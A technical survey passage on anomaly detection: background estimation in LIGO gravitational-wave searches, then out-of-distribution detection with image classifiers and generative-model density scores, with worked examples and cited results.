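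Suppose there are 16 bands and a glitch with ρ = 10 has all its power in one of them. The statistic is then about 50, and the score falls from 10 to about 1.6, well below the 5 that a trigger needs to survive. A glitch with ρ = 1,000 in a single band also scores about 1.6, so being louder doesn't raise its score. If the glitch with ρ = 10 instead spread its power evenly over half of the bands, in step with the template, it would score about 5.4 and survive.

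The test therefore works less well when a glitch resembles the template. Mergers of heavy black holes are the hardest case, because their signals have few cycles in the frequencies where LIGO is most sensitive, and some glitches look much like them. Usman and colleagues used 100 bands for neutron-star templates and 16 for heavier pairs. On two weeks of older LIGO data, at a false-alarm rate of one per 100 years, their pipeline could detect light pairs in a volume of space 20% to 30% larger than its predecessor could. The gain came from fewer high-scoring false alarms, mostly because of the additional bands, while the strength of the signals in the filters hardly changed.

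Data-quality vetoes don't depend on the shape of the signal. Each site has sensors that monitor its surroundings and the state of the instrument, and many of them do not respond to gravitational waves. When a sensor registers a disturbance known to affect the recording, the search discards that stretch of data. In the search that found the first signal, these vetoes removed two hours of data. The pipeline also zeroed 450 very loud bursts of unknown cause, 225 seconds in all. The cut-off for these bursts was about 30 times the loudness of the first signal on the same scale. Zeroing them could have removed an extremely loud merger, so the researchers inspected a plot of each burst for signs of one.

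The remaining problem, which the radio receivers also had, is that the noise level changes. In *Detecting Gravitational Waves in Data with Non-Gaussian Noise*, Zackay, Venumadhav and colleagues (2019) found that measuring LIGO's noise spectrum accurately takes about 1,000 seconds of data, but the spectrum can change within 10 seconds. They calculated the variance of the filter output in windows of about 15 seconds and found that it varied by 8–9%, compared with the 2% expected from chance alone. If the noise power is 10% higher than assumed, a trigger with ρ above 8 becomes 18 times as likely.

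One correction for a misestimated noise spectrum divides the filter output by its own standard deviation over the surrounding seconds, much as a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) radar scales its threshold to the neighbouring cells. This removes the main effect of the misestimate and leaves an error proportional to its square. The correction increased the search's detection volume for mergers by at least 15%.

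### Time slides

Some glitches survive all these defences, and nobody has a formula for how often. Nor can researchers record the noise alone, because nothing shields an observatory from gravitational waves. They measure the false-alarm rate with time slides instead:

1. Run the search on each site's data separately and list the triggers, with their times, templates and scores.
2. Add 0.1 seconds to every Livingston time. This is longer than the 15-millisecond window, so a real wave at Hanford can no longer pair with itself at Livingston.
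3. Look for coincidences again under the same rules. Every pair is now a product of chance. Its combined score is the square root of the sum of the two squared scores.
4. Repeat with shifts of 0.2 seconds, 0.3 seconds and so on.
5. Count the chance pairs that score higher than the candidate, and divide by the total length of the shifted data.

A recording of length T allows T/δ different shifts of size δ. Each shift supplies another stretch of length T, which gives a total background time of

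$$T_b = \frac{T^2}{\delta}$$

The search for the first signal, GW150914, had 16 days of usable data from both sites. About ten million shifts turned these into 608,000 years of background. The false-alarm rate of a candidate is then at most

$$\frac{n_C\,(1+n_b)}{T_b}$$

where $n_b$ is the number of chance pairs with a higher score. The 1 keeps the estimate above zero when there are none. The search divided its templates into three classes, since glitches set off short templates more often than long ones, and $n_C = 3$ allows for having looked in all three. No chance pair scored as high as GW150914, so its false-alarm rate was below 3 in 608,000 years, or one per 203,000 years. The probability of such a false alarm in 16 days is below 2 in 10 million.

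The second-best candidate in the same data had a false-alarm rate of one per 2.3 years, which gives a 2% chance of at least one such false alarm in the period. The collaborations did not claim it as a detection.

Background time grows with the square of the recording time. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) repeated the analysis with three times as much data, enough for about nine times the background time.

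Instead of modelling the noise, the method makes a few weaker assumptions, mainly that noise at the two sites is independent. Hanford once had two instruments, which shared many disturbances. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) points out that time slides, which shift one recording against the other, remove these shared disturbances from the background and so underestimate the false alarms for that pair. A disturbance that affected both Hanford and Livingston within 15 milliseconds would cause the same error.

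The noise also has to stay similar over the period. *Status of the joint LIGO--TAMA300 inspiral analysis* describes a search with the Japanese observatory TAMA300 that used shifts of 5 to 250 seconds, short enough that the noise had little time to drift. The GW150914 search used every possible shift and so paired some data recorded many days apart. Usman and colleagues accept this only if data quality changes little over the whole period.

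Real signals in the data cause a less harmful error. A strong signal at one site can pair with noise at the other and add high-scoring events to the background, as GW150914 did. *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016) notes that this makes the false-alarm estimate too high, which may hide some weak signals but does not lead to more false claims.

The 608,000 years still contain only 16 days of glitches in different combinations. *On the background estimation by time slides* (Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues, 2009) showed that the error in the estimated rate stops shrinking after a certain number of shifts. A kind of glitch that happens once a year and did not happen in those 16 days is missing from the background. But it could cause a false alarm only if it occurred during the search and coincided with something similar at the other site.

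A second pipeline, GstLAL, estimated the distribution of triggers that appeared at only one site and used it, instead of time slides, to calculate how often two would coincide. Its false-alarm probability for GW150914 was 1.4 in 100 billion, far below the bound from time slides. But the calculation assumed that noise is equally likely to set off any of the roughly 1,000 templates in a group. Because real noise might not behave that way, the collaborations quoted the time-slide bound.

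Time slides measure the background in the same weeks of data that the search covers, whereas a threshold can be set using older calibration data. If a new kind of glitch becomes common, the measured false-alarm rate rises at once, and weak signals can no longer be distinguished from the background. Unfamiliar noise then mostly causes missed signals, while the stated false-alarm rate stays roughly correct.

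### Learned searches and the 2022 challenge

A neural network can learn to recognise mergers from examples of noise with and without simulated signals. It runs much faster than a large filter bank, and it might learn to reject glitches that no one has described. *MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2022) describes the first challenge to compare such searches on continuous data. Four teams entered learned searches. The established pipelines PyCBC and cWB also took part; cWB looks for excess power common to both sites without using templates.

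The organisers prepared four datasets of increasing difficulty, each with a month of test data that the teams had not seen. The first three had simulated Gaussian noise, and the fourth had real LIGO noise from 2019. The signals in the third and fourth came from the same distribution, with black holes of 7 to 50 solar masses, so only the noise differed. Each search processed the month twice, once as pure noise and once with simulated mergers added. Its output on the pure noise set the detection threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. The share of mergers above that threshold, weighted by mass, gave the volume of space that the search covers. The "sensitive distance" is the radius of a sphere with that volume.

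The table gives sensitive distances in megaparsecs (one megaparsec is 3.26 million light years).

| Search | Simulated noise, 1 false alarm a month | Real noise, 1 a month | Real noise, 100 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | 1,577 | 1,544 | 1,722 |
| cWB | 1,252 | 1,229 | 1,407 |
| TPI FSU Jena (learned) | 1,488 | 0 | 258 |
| Virgo-AUTh (learned) | 1,241 | 1,092 | 1,609 |
| MFCNN (learned) | 356 | 650 | 1,269 |
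| CNN-Coinc (learned) | 402 | 0 | 961 |

At one false alarm a month, the best learned search reached at least 93% of PyCBC's sensitive distance in Gaussian noise and at least 70% in real noise. The number of mergers a search can find depends on the volume it covers, which is proportional to the cube of the distance, so these figures correspond to about 80% and 34% of PyCBC's volume.

The Jena network performed best on all three datasets with Gaussian noise but detected no signals in real noise, even at ten false alarms a month. About ten stretches of noise must therefore have scored higher than all of the roughly 96,000 simulated mergers. When a network gives a few glitches very high scores, the threshold that holds false alarms to a fixed rate also excludes the signals.

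All four teams had trained on real noise, so lack of exposure to it cannot explain this. The test month came from the same 81 days of recordings that the organisers had given the teams, with Livingston's data shifted in time by random amounts. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the 54-layer Virgo-AUTh network could represent glitches better than Jena's simpler one. They also found that learned searches generally had trouble checking whether the signals at the two sites agreed, which PyCBC does by requiring coincidence and a shared template.

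One false alarm a month is far too many to support a claim of discovery. PyCBC can reach much lower rates with little extra computation, because a time slide only re-pairs triggers that PyCBC has already found. A network that takes both sites' data as one input has to process the whole recording again for each time slide. The Virgo-AUTh network needed about 1.5 hours per month of data, so a background of 1,000 years would have taken about two years on the challenge's computer. CNN-Coinc avoided this by analysing each site's data separately, but it was much less sensitive.

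### Learned searches since the challenge

The Virgo-AUTh team later developed AresGW, which caught up with PyCBC under the challenge's conditions. *Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms* (Koloniari, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) tested its first version on the challenge's month of real noise, with ten different sets of simulated mergers. At one false alarm a month, it reached an average distance of 1,575 megaparsecs, 2% farther than PyCBC had reached. PyCBC had used a standard configuration that was not tuned to the challenge's range of masses.

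A 2% lead means little because the result depends so much on which month of noise is used. Koloniari and colleagues also tested the same mergers with ten different months' worth of noise from the same 81 days. The number of detections ranged from 1,668 to 3,470, and the distance from 1,459 to 1,575 megaparsecs. The challenge's own month gave the longest distance of the ten. They did not run PyCBC on the other nine, so it is unclear how much its distance would have varied. When they changed the mergers but not the noise, detections varied by only a few per cent. At a rate of one false alarm a month, the threshold in a month-long test depends on the one or two highest-scoring pieces of noise, so a single glitch can change the result greatly. At 100 false alarms a month, the detections varied much less.

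The challenge's organisers had removed only the mergers in one early catalogue, so the month of test noise still contained about ten others. When Koloniari and colleagues removed these too, average detections rose from 2,913 to 3,471, because the mergers no longer raised the threshold by counting as false alarms. The distance rose by only 1%. The organisers' time shifts had separated each merger's Hanford and Livingston signals, so a network that strictly required a signal at both sites should hardly have responded to these mergers.

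Teams have also run learned searches on complete observing runs. Koloniari and colleagues report that a later version of AresGW found eight additional candidate mergers in data from LIGO's third run. *A Search for Binary Black Hole Mergers in LIGO O1-O3 Data* (2025) cites learned searches that recovered 40 and 38 of that run's 65 catalogued black-hole mergers with data from two observatories. The catalogue combines results from several pipelines, so no single pipeline would be expected to find all 65. The 2025 paper's own search covers the first three runs and, like the established pipelines, estimates its false-alarm rates from time-shifted data.

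The challenge's networks could not detect neutron-star mergers because they examined only a few seconds of data at a time. *A Fast and Scalable Transformer Pipeline for Binary Black Hole Detection* (2026) reports that learned searches for these mergers have since become about as sensitive as established offline searches on real data. It also warns that a learned search can perform well in tests and still fail to generalise to new observing conditions. The ten-month comparison does not show whether AresGW has this problem, because the training and test noise both came from the first half of the third observing run.

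## Image classifiers used to spot unfamiliar images

An image classifier learns its classes from labelled examples and assigns one of them to every image it receives, including images of things it was never trained on. The way to flag such images that takes the least extra computation is to calculate a score from numbers the classifier already produces. Detectors of this kind are not trained on outliers. They work well on images very unlike the training classes, but they miss many unfamiliar images that resemble one of those classes.

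### Two scores from one classifier

A neural network for K classes processes an image x in two stages. The first turns the image into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the features φ(x). The second computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k\, p_k(x)$$

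The score on the right is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the network assigns to the class it chooses. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), after observing that it tends to be higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified images and outliers. The detector therefore flags an image as unfamiliar when its MSP is below the threshold.

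Suppose a network for airplanes, cats and trucks gives an image the logits 1, 6 and 2. The probability of "cat" is then 98%, so a detector that flags images whose highest probability is below 70% accepts it. The detector would flag an image with logits of 2, 3 and 2.5, whose highest probability is only 51%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so lowering the first image's logits by 5, to −4, 1 and −3, still gives 98%. Two later scores, the maximum logit and the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials), also depend on the logits' overall level.

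The Mahalanobis score uses the features instead. Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). The designer computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class from the training images, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

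$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation relative to the usual variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10 within a class, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature and only 0.25 in the second. The formula assumes every class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. The method is the distance detector from the two-dimensional example in the first section, with one centre per class.

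Two later papers refine this score. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) scales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds a term for how much an image's distances to the different class means vary. A normal image is usually close to one mean and far from the others, while an outlier's distances tend to be more even.

### The case for reusing a classifier

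A designer can add either score to a network already in use, without retraining it or changing its answers. MSP needs almost no extra computation, and the Mahalanobis score needs one pass over the training images to estimate the means and the covariance. Neither score needs examples of outliers, which are by definition unknown before deployment, as *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) points out.

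Most tests use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the normal data. The table gives Kim and Yoon's miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformers Swin-B and ViT-B.

| Outliers | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (wild species) | 52% | 48% | 22% | 16% |
| Textures | 62% | 51% | 35% | 36% |
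| OpenImage-O (varied objects) | 62% | 56% | 39% | 37% |
| NINCO (hand-checked, closer to ImageNet) | 74% | 74% | 62% | 59% |
| SSB-Hard (very close to ImageNet) | 83% | 85% | 78% | 76% |

Kim and Yoon count the first three sets as far from ImageNet and the last two as near. Every score works better on the far sets. The figures for SSB-Hard somewhat understate performance, because some of its images contain objects from ImageNet classes, and correctly accepting those images is counted as a miss.

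The best classifiers do much better on distant outliers. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested EVA02-L, a transformer that classifies about 91% of ImageNet images correctly. It failed to flag 1.2% of plants from iNaturalist and 5.8% of OpenImage-O. These figures come from the best of 21 detectors for each outlier set, so a designer who has to choose one beforehand should expect more misses.

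### Features the classifier never learned

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that changing the score cannot make this approach reliable. An image's distance from the training features depends on which features the network learned, and training favours only those that help distinguish the known classes.

In the simplest experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly. The Mahalanobis score then detected dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. If the scores for dogs and for familiar images were Gaussian with equal spread, such a detector would catch about 6.5% of dogs while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar images.

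A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks using little more than a feature for fur or a face, and dogs have both. A feature for muzzle shape would distinguish dogs from cats, but it would hardly have reduced the network's errors in training, so training did not favor it. When Li and colleagues plotted the network's features, those for dog images overlapped almost entirely with those for cat images.

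Confidence fails for the same reason, since the network computes its logits from the same features. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, then showed it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same spread of confidence as for real trucks. The dogs were clearly visible, so poor image quality does not explain the result.

A network can separate three classes using crude features, but it needs much finer ones to tell apart the more than one hundred dog breeds in ImageNet. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four ImageNet networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16) and three sets of outliers. One outlier set, ImageNet-OOD, contains classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection that do not overlap with ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes.

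For each combination, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns to tell normal images from outliers using labeled features of both. No real detector has this advantage. On the harder outlier sets, the oracle still could not cleanly separate the two groups when tested on images held back from its training. They call 1 minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong. A linear oracle can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary, so it would fail on outliers that surround the normal images on all sides, which a distance score would easily detect. A more flexible oracle might also detect differences that this one missed. But the result is good evidence that some outliers have nearly the same features as normal images, even in networks trained on 1,000 classes.

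### Useful features among irrelevant ones

The oracle did much better than the Mahalanobis score, so the features contain information that the score doesn't capture. Variation in irrelevant directions obscures differences in the useful ones, as it did for the distance detector in the first section. With 768 independent coordinates, the same as the number of features in ViT-B, that detector would catch only about 8% of anomalies at distance 3.

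Li and colleagues measured this loss by using the outliers to help choose which directions the Mahalanobis score would use. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to normal images and outliers together. They then kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, this nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

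The best directions to keep depend on the outliers. In ViT-S/16, the 32 directions selected with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and iNaturalist images considerably worse. A designer who does not know which outliers will arrive therefore cannot know which directions to keep. Relative Mahalanobis, a variant that compares the distance to a class with the distance to the training data as a whole, is meant to discount irrelevant directions using normal images alone. Li and colleagues found that on transformers it helped very little or made detection worse.

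The covariance matrix can emphasise the wrong directions. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance of ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did, the model fit normal images less and less accurately but became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. This is probably because the inverse covariance magnifies directions in which normal images hardly vary, whether or not outliers differ from them there.

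### Confidence and ambiguity

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures how clearly one known class outscores the others, not whether the image belongs to any of them. An image that belongs to none of the known classes can therefore have a high MSP, and one that does belong to a known class can have a low MSP.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so more than one label is correct. The network divides its probability among those labels, which lowers its confidence score even though the image is normal. Li and colleagues compared such images with ImageNet-OOD and found that confidence-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A threshold set for 5% false alarms overall therefore flags ambiguous images more often than other normal images.

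Normal images that the classifier gets wrong are also harder to tell from outliers. Krumpl and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability (MSP) on 56 versions of ResNet-50. Its mean AUROC for separating outliers from normal images was 0.907 when the normal images were correctly classified and 0.677 when they were misclassified. The AUROC of a score based on distance to the nearest training images fell much less, from 0.891 to 0.840.

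Outliers can also receive high confidence. On striped patterns from the Textures collection, every confidence-based score Li and colleagues tried did about as well as chance. Stripes can be strong evidence for one class over the rest, perhaps because a few ImageNet classes, such as zebras, have them.

Across 14 networks and the same three outlier sets, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate. The maximum logit, the energy score and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) each missed more than 60%. Kim and Yoon tested MSP on other networks and partly different outliers, and their figures also average 66%. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, the feature-based score Mahalanobis++ missed 47%, so Li and colleagues' average applies to confidence-based scores but overstates the miss rate of the best feature-based ones.

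Combining the two kinds of score helps only in some cases. Li and colleagues added MSP to the Mahalanobis score. The sum worked better on textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores fail when outliers and normal images have the same features.

Another proposal is to train several networks, or estimate a range of plausible ones, and flag images on which they disagree. This disagreement reflects uncertainty about which network is right for the known classes. It shrinks as training data accumulate, while the number of unknown classes stays the same. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that this method got worse at detecting outliers as they added training data.

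### Whether larger models solve it

Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more features, including some that their final task doesn't need. This is the most promising reply to Li and colleagues, and their own results partly support it. They tested twelve networks, up to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a large transformer that learned its features from a huge collection of unlabeled internet images. Between ResNet-50 and DINOv2, misses on ImageNet-OOD fell from 80% to 45% with the maximum logit as the score, and from 77% to 56% with the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

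The error of the oracle, which had access to the outliers beforehand, fell slowly and was still over 5% with DINOv2. A 5% error is an AUROC of 0.95, which would mean missing about 25% of outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate if the scores were Gaussian with equal spread. The best of six ordinary detectors still did much worse than the oracle. Using the outliers to select the directions again recovered much of the difference, so the larger model had learned useful features that the detectors could not pick out.

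Some of the apparent benefit of scale comes from training data that include the supposed outliers. Li and colleagues compared MSP across 54 networks and found a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD among those first trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, although their accuracy on the 1,000 standard classes was hardly different from that of the others. EVA02-L, which missed only 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD in tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, had also trained on ImageNet-21K. Such a network has already seen these classes in training, so its result is closer to that of a detector trained on examples of what to reject.

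Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for harder outliers within ImageNet. Another team had rechecked all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and left 2,597 without a class, either because none fitted or because the annotators were unsure. At least two people examined each of these images for Rozumnyi and colleagues, using reverse image search and descriptions from a language model. The researchers kept 655 images that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray.

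The best of the 21 detectors missed 80.2% of these images with ResNet-50 and 64.4% with DINOv3-7B, which has about 260 times as many parameters. With EVA02-L, the miss rate was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. The sampling error is under two percentage points, so the small size of the set doesn't explain the difference.

This is close to a worst case, because the set contains only images that had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet. The training images probably contain similar mistakes, so the networks may have learned to call some of these fish electric rays. But mislabelled training data cannot be the whole explanation. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, which match images with text and had no training specific to ImageNet. Given only the names of the 1,000 classes, the best model missed 71.8%.

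With the vision-language models, the designer can also add a list of names for things outside the known classes, and flag an image if too much of its similarity to the text falls on the added names. The table shows the eight models' average misses with different lists.

| Added names | Average missed | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| General dictionary terms unlike any ImageNet class | 74.6% | 68.9% |
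| Lookalikes of each class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the outliers | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The same models separate most of the outliers once the designer supplies the right names. Their features distinguish a barb from a ray, but the designer has to include barbs in the detector's list of possible outliers. Li and colleagues found the same in a different kind of network when they used the outliers to choose the directions. Lists of lookalikes are a practical improvement because they require guesses about outliers but no pictures of them. However, they still leave more than half of this set undetected.

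### The effect of the training recipe

If a detector depends on the features a network has learned, it should also depend on how the network was trained. Krumpl and colleagues tested this with 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They applied 21 detectors to each network and used eight sets of outliers, ranging from classes close to ImageNet to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

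Earlier studies had suggested that a more accurate classifier is also better at detecting outliers. Krumpl and colleagues found that this held only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50. Most of the networks below that level had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to deliberately altered images but lowers its accuracy. Above 76.2%, detection became slightly worse as accuracy rose. The decline was weak on average across detectors (a rank correlation of −0.08), but it was steep for SCALE and ReAct, which adjust unusually strong activations in the network, and negligible for some others.

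MixUp and CutMix are two training methods that raise accuracy but harm detection. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Both train the network to spread its probability over two classes. Krumpl and colleagues found that such methods compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so normal images and outliers overlap more. Adopting a more accurate classifier can therefore make detection worse, and the usual accuracy test would not reveal it.

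The kind of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. Many detectors performed at or near their best on the original ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop and test them. Performance can fall even further when the architecture changes. Kim and Yoon found that ASH-S, which removes weak activations and amplifies the rest, was one of the two best detectors on ResNet-50. On Swin-B, its average AUROC was 0.23, which means it usually ranked outliers as more normal than the normal images.

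Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores that use distances or correlations between features for networks with modern training recipes, because these scores depend less on the size of individual activations. GRAM compares correlations between features in several layers with those in the training data. Its AUROC was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower on the other networks than on the original one. SCALE had a better average rank but varied more.

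Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, try to choose a detector by measuring how tightly the network's features cluster around each class mean and how evenly those means are spaced. A simple model uses these measurements to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors, without needing any outliers for the new network. They fitted the model on VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice.

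That comparison overstates how useful the shortlist is, since a user would still have to pick the right detector from it. The tests also used smaller image collections than ImageNet. Even so, the method could help a designer avoid a detector that fails on a particular network. It would not have helped detect dogs with the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, because every detector on the shortlist would have used features in which dogs and cats look almost the same.

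## Generative models that learn only normal data

The classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks missed dogs because its task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats. A generative model has the broader task of learning the probability distribution of the normal data, down to the individual pixels, so that it can produce new examples. A designer can then flag any input with a low probability density under the model, without class labels or a list of outliers. But such models often give higher density to images of an entirely different kind than to the images they learned from.

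### Density as an outlier score

Christopher Bishop proposed this use of density in 1994, and the case for it is strong in theory. Outliers should lie where normal data are rare. Choosing the threshold on held-out normal data sets the false-alarm rate. With more data and larger models, the estimated density should approach the true one, so the detector should keep improving.

Researchers have studied one type of model, the normalising flow, especially closely. This is an invertible neural network f that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x). Training adjusts f so that normal images turn into samples from a standard Gaussian. The density of an image then follows from

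$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal{N}(f(x);\,0, I) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term increases as z gets closer to the origin. The second measures how much f expands the space around x. Papers in this field call the result the likelihood of the image.

The approach does work on some data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tested 47 tabular datasets and rarely found outliers with higher likelihood than normal rows. It attributes this to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features than images do.

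### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. Glow assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The paper reports likelihood as the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The photographs needed 3.46 bits per value and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average house number needed about 3,300 fewer bits than the average photograph.

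PixelCNN and variational autoencoders had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models hardly changed the result. The problem did not occur in reverse, since a Glow model trained on house numbers gave photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per value.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the expansion term, which accounted for most of the difference in likelihood between the house numbers and the photographs. But a version of Glow that expands space equally everywhere also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. The approximate explanation they derived for that version is that house-number images have about the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them. Moving the pixel values of any image towards mid-grey also raised its likelihood.

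### A worked example in 3,072 dimensions

A perfect model can make the same mistake. Suppose normal images really do follow a standard Gaussian in d = 3,072 dimensions, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. Then

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$$

The squared length of a normal sample is about 3,072, so the last term averages −0.5 nats per dimension (a nat is 1.44 bits). For outliers with the same mean but a variance of 0.25, the last term averages −0.125, so they score 0.375 nats higher per dimension, or about 1,150 nats in all. The log density of normal samples has a standard deviation of only 39 nats. Practically every outlier therefore scores as more normal than every normal sample, and the AUROC is close to 0.

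The two groups are nevertheless easy to tell apart by length, which is about 55.4 ± 0.7 for normal samples and about 27.7 for the outliers. Density is probability per unit of volume. It is highest at the origin, but there is so little volume nearby that normal samples practically never fall there. Almost all of them lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 55 from the origin.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity that separates the two effects at work. For normal data P, outliers Q and a model p,

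$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = D(Q\|p) - D(P\|p) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The divergence D measures how badly the model describes a distribution, and the entropy H measures how spread out that distribution is. The left-hand side should be positive for a useful detector. In the Gaussian example, the model's poor description of the outliers contributes 0.318 nats per dimension, but their much smaller spread contributes −0.693, so the sum is −0.375. Likelihood can therefore fail when outliers are simpler than normal data, as house numbers are simpler than photographs.

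### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raised a more general problem. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates of the data, the density changes as well:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Suppose a measurement x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, so values near 1 are common and values near 0 are rare. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1. If the instrument records z = x⁴ instead, no information is lost, because x is the fourth root of z. But the density of z is 0.62 when x = 0.9 and 50 when x = 0.1, so a detector that flags low densities would now flag the common values of x near 1. If the instrument recorded x², the density would be 1 everywhere, and the detector could not use it to rank the values.

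Le Lan and Dinh proved that transforming a single coordinate can put data points in almost any order by density. Even if the transformed data must follow the same distribution as the original, some change of coordinates swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier. Mapping images to a standard Gaussian, as a flow does, therefore doesn't determine which images are outliers.

Their example with pixel colours uses ordinary coordinates. Almost all the pixels are black or nearly black, spread over 1,000 units of colour space. About one in 1,000 is white, and the white pixels fill a single unit, so white and black have the same density. One in 10,000 is a particular dark grey that also fills one unit, so its density is a tenth of theirs. A density score therefore flags the dark grey pixels, which hardly stand out from the black, and accepts the white ones.

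Le Lan and Dinh conclude that, given unlimited data, a detector's answers should not depend on the coordinates used to represent the data. In a review, the machine-learning group appliedAI TransferLab considers this requirement too strict, because a method that learned only from normal data could not meet it and still reliably find outliers. The group defends density scores when outliers are rare, overlap little with normal data and are spread widely through the chosen coordinates. House-number images probably don't meet the last condition, because there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

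Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that an input normal data could never produce has zero density in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes every image possible, so none has exactly zero density.

### When a worse model detects better

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best score for detecting outliers is the ratio of their density to the density of normal data. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. A generative model of normal data estimates only the second density, and Li and colleagues show in one dimension that improving the model can make detection worse.

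In the example, normal data follow N(0,1), outliers follow N(2,1), and the model is N(μ,1), which is exact when μ = 0. The table compares the exact model with two wrong ones and adds outliers on the other side of the normal data.

| Model of normal data | AUROC, outliers at N(2,1) | AUROC, outliers at N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), exact | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| N(−1,1) | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| N(−3,1) | 0.921 | 0.081 |

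The exact model flags values far from 0 on either side, including normal values below 0. Moving the model's centre to the left makes its score fall steadily as x rises, so it ranks values in the same order as the likelihood ratio for outliers at 2. This error amounts to assuming that outliers lie to the right, so it makes detection worse when they lie to the left.

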